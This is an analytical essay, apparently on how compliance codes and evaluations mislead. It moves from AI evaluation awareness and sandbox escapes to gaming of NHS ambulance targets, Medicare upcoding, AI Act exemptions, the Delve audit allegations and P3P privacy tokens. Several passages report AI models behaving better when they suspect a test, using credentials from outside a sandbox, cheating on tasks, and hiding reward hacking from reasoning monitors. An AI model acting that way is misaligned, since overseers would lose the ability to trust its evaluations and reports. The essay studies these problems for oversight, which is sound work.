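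In Anthropic's own audits, investigators used tools that read a model's internal state, and an AI judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, because a buyer needs to know the size of the effect more than its frequency.

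An invented case shows how much suspicion of a test could affect a model's measured failure rate. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and fails in 10 of the 1,000. If suspicion makes no difference, its failure rate in use should be about 1 per cent. If all 10 failures came from the 40 unsuspecting runs, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is 25 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as for System B's second language, except that unsuspecting runs, though rare in the test, may make up nearly all of real use. An evaluator can check which runs the failures came from, but 40 unsuspecting runs is a small sample, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

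peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect by adding one line to a task built to tempt models into cheating. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1 the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls this very tentative, since it was a couple of days' work on a single task. Still, under a rule that allowed cheating in up to 10 per cent of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass or fail depending on whether the tester had mentioned the test.

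A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. If it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may decide that nobody can get hurt and behave worse than it would in a real setting, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better because it believes somebody is judging its conduct, as it may. Järviniemi and colleagues tracked the two beliefs separately. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2 per cent of the 100-exercise runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often.

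In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security reported that month on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. It also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledged makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

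If the sandbox tests resemble use, the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is very good news, but the rating doesn't rest on those tests alone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Anthropic had already moved its rating from "very low" to "low" when it assessed the 5.1 models, because the incidents in security tests had made it less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside commentary, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with "low" but criticises other parts of the assessment. A program that received only the word "low" would have no information about how much of the rating came from measured behaviour and how much from an allowance for doubt.

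### Good scores that don't carry over

A model can do well on a test without recognising that it is being tested, if its training included enough similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test, even though that test placed the model in fictional dilemmas rather than asking it for advice. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories of AIs behaving well.

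The experiment distinguishes between a model that has practised on similar cases and one that has learned something more general. Both could reach the required score, and both would then receive the status code `satisfied`. Only a different kind of test would tell them apart. This can happen without cheating, since a developer who sees a model fail a published test will naturally train it on similar cases and may sincerely believe that the problem is fixed.

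The same pattern may appear in peralice's results. On a benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task not designed as a trap, and peralice judged that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. One ordinary task is limited evidence, but if that judgement is right, most of the improvement was in recognisable traps, which customers don't set.

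### How far the replies go

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is not evidence that it behaves badly in use. An honest accountant may guess that an auditor has planted an error and report it exactly as she would have done anyway. Anthropic's published principles ask the same of Claude, which may mention that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences could be real. The 96 per cent figure therefore weakens the evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves well when unobserved, but it doesn't show that the model misbehaves.

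The little evidence available suggests that a model which constantly suspects tests will suspect them much less in ordinary work, so this suspicion may not make it behave well there. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for how often a model voiced awareness of a simulation in the company's real internal traffic. That figure is for a different model and a slightly different belief, but it is far below the 96 per cent.

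A stronger reply is that newer models did attack less, and Opus 5.5 never attacked in either of AISI's studies. Anthropic found something similar when it replayed a separate incident of its own. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates the company called concerning, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. It was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI says it can't confidently credit the training. Both explanations could be true, and the stated reasons in the table give some support to training, since the newer Claude models mostly refused on grounds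 of scope or harm. But a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might well give those reasons too.

Kutasov and colleagues give the best reason for optimism, because they found training that improved behaviour in situations unlike the training itself. If developers can do this reliably, a good score will be stronger evidence of how a system behaves outside the test. The study's separate audits are also a practical way to check whether the training has worked, and an assessor could ask for the same comparison.

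Buyers could rely less on tests and more on monitoring the system in use, which would catch failures that no test had provoked. Surprise tests would help for a related reason. But monitoring is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the study behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

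### Which codes become false

A code that describes the present becomes false when what it describes changes for the worse. Suppose a product was coded `satisfied` for staying within its authorised targets while it ran on GPT-5.5, and its maker then switched to GPT-6 Astra. If the rule is the one AISI's exercises tested, the code is now wrong, because the new model breaks the rule in about a third of runs. The same happens if a supplier tests Fable with its safeguards on and attaches the result to Mythos. The AI Act's risk class depends mainly on what a system is for, so the class of the benefits office's chatbot would probably become false if the office let it assess who qualifies, even with the same model.

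If a supplier has updated the model and nobody has repeated the test, the code is uncertain but not necessarily wrong. The new version may be better, as Mythos 5.1 was. Evaluation awareness also makes codes uncertain. Mythos 5.2 kept within its sandbox in about 97 per cent of scenarios, and no one has shown that it behaves differently in real use. A score that came from practising on similar cases is accurate as a score, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in the customer's office.

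Product changes hardly affect the accuracy of some codes. A BS EN 18286 certificate doesn't cover how a particular model behaves, and a record that one payment was refused remains correct after any number of updates. A finding that names the version, the settings and the date, such as "Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3 per cent of these runs, with cyber safeguards off", can't become false later, though it becomes less useful as the product changes. A plain `satisfied` can become false, because most readers will take it as a statement about today.

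Resolving an uncertain code to true or false requires a record of what happened in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover once a system is running if nobody collected it from the beginning. If the chatbot's supplier changed the model in March and the council never logged which version answered which claimant, an inquiry in September could still retest both versions. It could not work out which of them had told a self-employed claimant not to apply.

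## How organisations and models game the categories

The supplier in that example may have changed its model without considering the council's code. Other codes are wrong because someone benefits from a better one. Gaming means changing a report, or the thing it measures, to obtain a better category without serving the category's purpose. An honest error can produce the same false code as gaming, and a real improvement can produce the same good code, so a buyer who has only the code can't tell whether it reflects gaming, error or improvement.

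Records from English ambulance services show how an investigator can tell gaming from poor record-keeping. From 2002 the government rated each service partly on whether it reached 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe how inspectors counted each service's responses by the time they took. Normally the count falls unevenly as the times get longer, with no spike at 8 minutes. One service's record had a dramatic spike there, which implied that staff had "corrected" times just over the limit. Another service had a spike at every whole minute because staff had entered many times by hand and rounded them. The rounding would have turned some misses into successes, but staff also rounded to minutes that had no bearing on the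 target, so the inspectors attributed it to poor record-keeping.

For less obvious cases, the inspectors used the number of responses recorded between 7 and 8 minutes to predict the number between 8 and 9. A service with far fewer than predicted had probably recorded some of them as under 8 minutes. A service that had become faster would have more short response times, but no sudden drop after 8 minutes.

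### Four situations behind one good result

No set of targets covers everything an organisation does. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) divide performance in the English National Health Service (NHS) by how measurable it is. Some of the government's priorities have good measures, which Bevan and Hood call "dials". Others have only imperfect measures, or "tin openers", which suggest where to look but don't provide an answer. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, since it may be high only because the hospital takes sicker patients. Other priorities have no usable data, and the rest of the NHS's work is what the government treats as less important.

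Targets can use only the available indicators, which either measure performance directly ("dials") or prompt further inquiry ("tin openers"). A government that relies on targets assumes that the measured part of performance can represent the whole. That assumption would be bold even if everyone behaved well, and gaming makes it bolder because managers have a reason to neglect whatever the targets leave out.

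An organisation that reports a target as met could be in any of four situations.

| What has happened | Example from the English health service |
|---|---|
| Performance is good, including the parts nobody measures | Essex's ambulance service improved its staffing and bought new vehicles |
| Measured work is good at the expense of unmeasured work | A hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments |
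| The figures are accurate but the purpose is lost | Hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they could see them within the four-hour limit |
| The organisation missed the target and somebody changed the data | Ambulance staff altered response times to less than 8 minutes |

Essex is only a probable example of the first situation, because nobody measured the rest of the service's work. The second can cause serious harm. At the eye hospital, follow-up appointments had no target, and delays to them caused 25 patients to lose their vision over two years. Bevan and Hood think the true number is probably higher.

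The supplier of the benefits chatbot could reach `satisfied` in the same four ways. It could improve the chatbot overall, or improve the tested topics and let the others deteriorate. It could also train the chatbot to reply "please contact the office" to every hard question, if the testers don't count that as a mistake, or delete failed questions from the results. In each case, the purchasing program would add the product to its list.

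Bevan and Hood also sort the people who run services by motive. "Saints" report their own failures. "Honest triers" don't advertise failures but don't hide them either. "Reactive gamers" share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and falsify data to conceal what they are doing. The proportions can change over time, because honest triers who see gamers being rewarded learn that they lose out by being honest.

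### Why effort moves to the measured task

Effort can drift away from unmeasured work without anyone being dishonest. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. In a simple version, she spends *t*₁ hours on a measured task and *t*₂ on an unmeasured one. The employer pays her a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of measured output. Her effort costs her *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), which depends on her total hours and not on how she divides them. She therefore chooses her hours to maximise

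*b t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

If she moves one hour from the second task to the first, she gains *b* without working any harder. So if *b* is even slightly above zero, she moves all her hours to the first task. If *b* is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her time as the employer asks, because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

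Suppose the chatbot's developer can work on accuracy, which the office tests, or on making answers clear to confused claimants, which it doesn't. The value to claimants is the days spent on one multiplied by the days spent on the other. With no bonus, the developer works 100 days and splits them evenly, for a value of 50 × 50 = 2,500. With a bonus for the test score, the developer works 120 days, all on accuracy, so the office gets more work and a better score while the value to claimants falls to 120 × 0 = 0. For this reason, Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be the best arrangement even when one task has a good measure. They also show that an employer may do better to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

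The all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption about costs. A developer who gets bored with one task, or who cares about claimants, will move only part of their effort. English ambulance services are a useful test of this milder prediction because their ratings gave different weights to four response-time standards.

| Standard | Weight in the ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2003–04 |
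|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

England had 32 services in the first of those years and 31 in the second. The big improvement was on the key target, which most of them had been missing. Performance on less urgent calls didn't collapse as it would have in the simple model, probably because services found new resources as well as moving existing ones. But it got worse when the minor target lapsed for six months in 2004.

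### Faster treatment and altered records in the NHS

The ambulance target was part of England's "star rating" system, which ran from 2001 to 2005. Each NHS organisation received between zero and three stars, based on a few key targets and a longer list of lesser ones, about 50 in all. The government published the results and "named and shamed" the worst. Of the 12 hospitals that got no stars in the first year, six lost their chief executives. Scotland and Wales also set waiting-time targets, but didn't rank their hospitals or punish managers for missing the targets, so the three countries form a natural experiment.

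England improved much more than Scotland and Wales. Bevan and Hood report that at the end of March 2003, hardly anyone on an English waiting list had officially been waiting more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent in Scotland and 16 per cent in Wales. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients in English emergency departments stayed more than four hours. By the spring of 2004 that had fallen to 5.3 per cent, although more people were using the departments. English ambulance services met the 8-minute target on average from 2003, while those in Scotland and Wales were still below 60 per cent in the middle of the decade. The Welsh government had set the same target for 2001. When its ambulance service missed it, the government lowered the figure to 65 per cent and then to 60, but the service missed those targets too.

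Bevan and Hamblin cite research that found the differences between the UK's health services did not come from their overall funding, even though English health spending was rising quickly. The Welsh ambulance service also spent more per head than rural services in England.

Gaming also occurred on a large scale. The inspectors found altered response times in about a third of English ambulance services. In 2002 the Audit Commission, which checked public spending, spot-checked 41 NHS organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The National Audit Office had earlier found that nine organisations had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at 7 to 33 per cent in the studies they reviewed. Nobody audited the data systematically, so the true share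 could be outside that range.

Gaming explains only part of the improvement in ambulance results. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6 per cent, while some services had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. In emergency departments, 69 per cent of patients surveyed for 2002–03 said they had spent less than four hours there. In the survey for 2004–05, 77 per cent said so, but the official figure was 96 per cent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the two surveys together suggest that waits did get shorter and that the official figures understated them. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, saying that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much worse unmeasured care became.

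Altered times were also the easiest kind of gaming to detect. Each ambulance service decided which calls belonged in category A, and the proportion ranged from less than 10 per cent of emergency calls to more than 50 per cent. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could reach it in time, or reclassified it afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. Some services also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within 8 minutes. The recorded times would then be accurate, but rural patients would wait longer.

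These tactics weaken the medical case for the target. The government had expected faster responses to save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people having heart attacks. That kind of forecast relies on an observed link between response times and survival. According to Goodhart's law, such links tend to break down once someone uses them for control, because the people who produce the data change their behaviour.

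The records also contain threshold effects, where results crowd just on the favourable side of a boundary. The number of patients leaving emergency departments peaked at four hours, and Bevan and Hood say that ambulance services tried to meet the 75 per cent target but not to exceed it. Managers have a further reason to hold back if the government bases next year's target on this year's result. Bevan and Hood quote a saying about Soviet factories, that a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan but never 125. Similarly, an AI developer whose system scores 96 per cent under a 90 per cent rule could let accuracy slip by five points to save money and keep the same code.

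Exposure alone didn't stop the practice. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet up to three years later, between April 2005 and July 2006, its control-room staff changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls. Bevan and Hood still preferred repairing the target system to abandoning it, because the alternatives had failed in other ways.

### Sicker patients on paper

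Ambulance services faced only one boundary. When a scheme has many categories, an organisation can also look for the most profitable one its evidence will support. American health economists call this "upcoding" and have measured it in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, depending on the diagnosis group. It paid much more for serious respiratory infections than for simple pneumonia, and telling the two apart took some judgement. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner tracked the share of such patients in the best-paid group between 1989 and 1996. It rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that remained non-profit, by 23 points in hospitals that remained for-profit, and by 37 points in hospitals that converted from non-profit to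 for-profit. Changes in patients' health are unlikely to explain why the increase varied with ownership.

The private insurers in Medicare have a similar incentive. Medicare pays them more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, whereas in traditional Medicare a diagnosis doesn't affect most payments to doctors. Comparing the two directly would be misleading, because sicker people might choose one over the other. In *Upcoding* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton avoided this problem by looking at whole local markets. Switching between the two kinds of insurance doesn't change the average sickness of everyone in a county, but if private insurers record the same people as sicker, the county's recorded average rises as more people go private. For example, if private insurers' scores are 10 per cent too high and their share rises from 20 to 30 per cent, average recorded sickness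 rises by about 1 per cent, although nobody's health has changed.

Geruso and Layton found that private insurers' members had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference costs the public billions of dollars a year. It was larger where insurers and doctors belonged to the same organisation, which is what one would expect if insurers want more diagnoses on file, since doctors record them.

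The estimate measures a difference in recording, and some of the extra diagnoses are surely real ones that a doctor in traditional Medicare had no reason to write down. But an insurer that finds a member's untreated diabetes can bill for it without treating it, which raises the insurer's income and does nothing for the patient's health. The diagnosis code is accurate, and is the same one the insurer would record if it treated the disease. Checking codes for accuracy would therefore catch invented diagnoses but miss much of what the public pays for without benefit.

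### Deciding that a rule does not apply

Hospitals want the most serious category because it pays more. AI companies and their customers usually want the mildest category or, better still, to fall outside the rule altogether.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a human's conclusion. An employer that tells its recruiters to treat the score as one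 consideration among several can decide that the law doesn't apply.

To study the law's early effects, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The investigators found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The paper's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope, and outsiders cannot tell which. An employer whose audit turned out badly has a reason to decide that its tool is out of scope.

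In the two years since that study, the New York State Comptroller has audited the regulator itself. The audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Confirming those cases would often require information about how the employer used the score, but the gap still means that the department's low count was very weak evidence of compliance. Complaints were also a poor way to find offenders, since applicants who never hear about a tool are unlikely to complain about it.

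The European Union's AI Act gives providers a similar choice. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make. The provider makes this judgement itself and must write down its reasons before selling the system.

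The boundaries between categories are open to argument. If the benefits office wants software that reads applications and drafts a recommendation for a caseworker, the supplier could call this preparation. That description would be literally true even if caseworkers had three minutes for each file and accepted nearly every draft, in which case the software would in effect be making the decisions. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes business use of AI, classified 106 AI systems under a draft of the Act. It found 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and couldn't clearly place the other 40 per cent. Legislators later revised the text, so the proportions may have changed, but a company with an unclear case is unlikely to choose the high-risk class, where compliance is more expensive.

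The Act limits this in several ways. A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to assess things like their health, work or finances, is always high-risk if its use is on the list. That probably rules out the exemption for the benefits software and for most tools that rank job applicants. Authorities can ask for the provider's reasoning and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. Providers must also enter exempted systems in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this registration duty in the 2026 amendment, but the Parliament and the member states kept it. The New York researchers could not tell an exempt employer from one that was breaking the law, but with the database the public can at least see that a company has claimed the exemption. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so nobody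 yet knows how many providers will use the exemption or how often authorities will challenge them.

### The Delve allegations

A company that exempts itself from a rule still leaves an accurate record of what its product does. Others may send a favourable code that has no basis in their practices, as many websites did under P3P, the machine-readable privacy scheme. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of producing false compliance evidence for hundreds of companies.

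Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security and privacy certifications, and its customers include AI companies such as Lovable. Most of the accusations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security measures. Large American firms commonly require one before they buy software. These reports work much like AI compliance codes, in that the seller supplies evidence, an assessor tests it, and many buyers look only at whether the seller passed.

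In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes as an employee of one of Delve's former clients. The post describes pre-filled forms, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work. More seriously, DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without real checks. The main evidence comes from a spreadsheet, public until December 2025, that linked to clients' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files and found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of them.

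In 259 of the reports, an auditor was supposed to have tested whether the measures worked over a period of months. All 259 stated that there had been no security incidents, in a sentence with the same word missing. They also all stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles, and that no customer had left. If each client independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its key staff and roles unchanged, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 700 billion. The result depends on that assumption. At 99 per cent it would be about 7 per cent, but 99 per cent seems high for start-ups. A sentence that appears in every report also carries no information about any particular client.

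Delve denies the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company states that it provides only software and a draft, and that licensed auditors independently test the measures and issue the final report. It calls the pre-filled material templates for customers to edit, and argues that overlap is expected because most compliance platforms offer a fixed set of measures based on common standards. This is a good explanation for identical descriptions of security measures, but a weaker one for identical test results, unless those results were placeholders for the auditor to replace. They may have been, because the leaked files were drafts. However, DeepDelver alleges that auditors approved the same template for client after client. Comparing the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' working papers would do much to settle the matter.

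In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but rejected the claims about the audits. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. It also reports that on 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots. A day later, according to Infinity Compliance, the chief executive apologised for operational gaps during a period of rapid growth and offered every customer a free new audit from a new network of auditors. The apology did not admit fraud, and Y Combinator may have had other reasons for removing Delve.

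The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has since clarified the standard without mentioning Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that audits don't meet professional standards if the auditor fails to tailor them to each client's risks and so produces identical reports, risk assessments and tests. So if final reports did match the leaked drafts, the audits would be defective even if nobody meant to deceive. The article also warns that reviewing one file is often not enough, and suggests comparing about five from different partners in the firm. Before the allegations, the same journal's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* had cautioned that auditors' independence could come into question if they took referrals from a platform that promised its clients favourable outcomes.

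DeepDelver admits that the client company knew its policies were inaccurate and adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. The company later sent prospective customers questionnaire answers that it knew were false. Delve had reassured the company by naming well-known clients that used the same process. This is close to what Bevan and Hood feared, that honest triers would become gamers after seeing how others got their results. Some buyers never opened the report, but others asked for the evidence behind it, and the company lost several sales because it had none.

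Machine-readable evidence could make fabrication easier or harder. A digital signature, of the kind proposed for AI risk manifests, would be just as valid on a file of copied results. But a regulator that received these files in a common format could run a text search on all of them. Such a search of 494 reports almost immediately exposed the sentence about security software, which a person reading a single report would have had no reason to suspect.

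### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

An AI model can produce a similar pattern without anyone planning it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning, or have software read it, to catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks by getting good scores without doing the tasks properly. When they strongly penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intent and went on cheating.

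This can mislead a developer. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and openly discusses 90 of them. After the developer penalises such reasoning, the model takes 80 and discusses 40. The number discussed falls by 56 per cent, but the number taken falls by only 20 per cent. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would miss one shortcut in ten before the penalty and half of them after it.

This closely resembles the altered ambulance times. In both cases, a fairly informative measure became less informative once somebody attached a penalty to it, and the reported result improved more than the real one. The ambulance staff knew what they were changing, but a model could stop mentioning its shortcuts without knowing it was doing so, because ordinary training is enough to produce this pattern.

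In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The penalty lowered the score of attempts whose reasoning discussed a shortcut. An attempt avoided the penalty if it took no shortcut or took one without mentioning it, and in the second case it still got any points the shortcut earned. If some of the model's attempts already left shortcuts unmentioned, as one in ten did in the invented case, training only had to make such attempts more common. Holmström and Milgrom's worker chooses to shift her effort toward what is rewarded. Training makes that shift for the model, but the unmeasured part of the work suffers in the same way.

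The silence could still be intentional. The agents in OpenAI's July incident worked together to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, so models can reason about how they will be judged. The cause of the silence affects the remedy. If the penalty caused it, a developer can prevent it by leaving the reasoning out of the scoring, and Baker and colleagues advise against putting strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning. A model that hid its shortcuts for its own reasons might keep hiding them after the penalty was removed.

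A compliance scheme could create the same pressure by accident. Suppose a standard required that a model's reasoning mention shortcuts in fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, a limit that sounds sensible, is easy to compute and fits a machine-readable scheme. A developer whose model exceeded the limit would train the model until it passed. The developer could do this in good faith, receive `satisfied`, and have a model whose remaining shortcuts were harder to find than before.

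## P3P: a machine-readable compliance scheme that failed

Web companies came under similar pressure from an earlier machine-readable scheme, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). Its designers wanted browsers to read privacy policies on behalf of users, who had no time to read them. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist, helped write the P3P standard and later did much of the research on what went wrong. Her paper *Necessary But Not Sufficient* cites an estimate that reading the policy of every site one visits, just once a year, would take 244 hours. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, started the project in 1997. W3C (2002) announced the finished standard that April and described its designers as privacy advocates, technology leaders, data protection commissioners and online retailers.

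### Full and compact policies

A site that adopted P3P published its privacy policy as a file in XML, a format for structured data. Most of the file was multiple-choice answers, which the site grouped into "statements". Each statement listed one or more of 17 kinds of data, then gave the site's purposes for them (from 12 choices), who received them (from six) and how long the site kept them (from five). One statement might cover server logs and another the details of registered users.

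Fetching and reading this file took time, so P3P also let a site send a compact policy, a line of three- and four-letter tokens, with a cookie. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise her later. Compact policies were optional, but a site that used one had to do so in good faith and also publish a full policy.

Microsoft made the tokens important by building them into Internet Explorer 6, released in August 2001, before the standard was final. The browser treated cookies from the site a user was visiting more leniently than "third-party" cookies, which come from other companies, such as advertisers with a banner on the page. By default, it blocked any third-party cookie that had no compact policy (Microsoft, 2001). It also blocked those whose tokens showed that the company used personally identifiable information for secondary purposes without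 offering a choice. Few users changed the default.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found this compact policy on thousands of sites: `NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM`.

| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `NOI` | The site keeps no information identified with the visitor |
| `ADM` | It uses data to run the website |
| `DEV` | It uses data for research and development, without linking them to the visitor |
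| `PSAi` | It analyses data under an ID code instead of a name, if the visitor opts in |
| `COM` | It collects details of the visitor's computer |
| `NAV` | It collects the pages she visits and how long she stays |
| `OUR` | Companies that help to provide the service receive data, for that use only |
| `OTRo` | Other companies accountable to the site receive data, unless she opts out |
| `STP` | The site keeps data only as long as the task requires |
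| `IND` | The site may keep data indefinitely |
| `DEM` | It collects demographic data such as age, gender and income |

Answering a question on a W3C mailing list, Lyon (2001) explained that if a third-party cookie involved email addresses, Internet Explorer would accept it only if certain other tokens in the site's P3P policy ended in `i` or `o`. Lyon added that the site would then have to offer visitors the choice that the letter stood for. The browser could not verify that the site offered this choice, only that the letter was present.

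### Too complicated and too crude

The six types of recipient were a compromise. Some of P3P's designers argued that people only want to know whether a site shares their data. Company representatives replied that people would mind some kinds of sharing less than others, and this was followed by proposals to separate parent companies, subsidiaries, business partners and so on. At one point Cranor counted about three dozen proposed categories. When she later designed software to show P3P policies to users, she found no use for more than three.

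Critics called P3P's vocabulary too complicated and also too crude to describe what companies did. There was some truth in the first complaint. Commercial sites, for example, often chose the "historical" purpose, which was meant for government agencies that must preserve records by law. Cranor is less persuaded by the second complaint, because few critics gave concrete examples. She thinks the full vocabulary held up fairly well over ten years. It had a category for a visitor's precise location, which hardly any sites collected in 2002 but many did by 2012. However, it could not distinguish sharing with friends on a social network from sharing with the public.

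Compact policies were too crude because they had no statements to link each kind of data to its purposes and retention period. *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs et al., 2006) illustrates this with an invented site whose full policy contains two statements. The site uses people's preferences and browsing records for administration, development and anonymous customisation, and keeps them indefinitely. It also uses names, preferences and identifiers to make decisions about individuals, unless they opt out, but keeps those data only as long as necessary. The compact version is `NON DSP ADM DEV PSD IVDo OUR IND STP PHY PRE NAV UNI`. It lists four purposes, four kinds of data and two retention periods, which allow 32 combinations, but only nine apply to the site. Someone with only the tokens could not rule out that the site keeps names indefinitely.

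The real policy in the table has the same defect, since `STP` and `IND` can both be true only if they refer to different data. Similarly, if a site shared anonymous preferences but kept contact details private, its compact policy would indicate that it shared both. An accurate code could therefore make a company look less careful than it was and get its cookies blocked. Version 1.1 of the standard would have fixed this by grouping each statement's tokens in braces, but the working group closed in 2006 for lack of industry support, and Internet Explorer never adopted the change.

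### The truth, silence and nonsense

Internet Explorer's default rules gave companies a strange set of options for a third-party cookie.

| What the company sent with the cookie | What the browser did |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked it |
| Tokens admitting secondary use of identifiable data, with no choice | Blocked it |
| The same tokens, with a choice | Accepted it |
| A made-up word | Accepted it |

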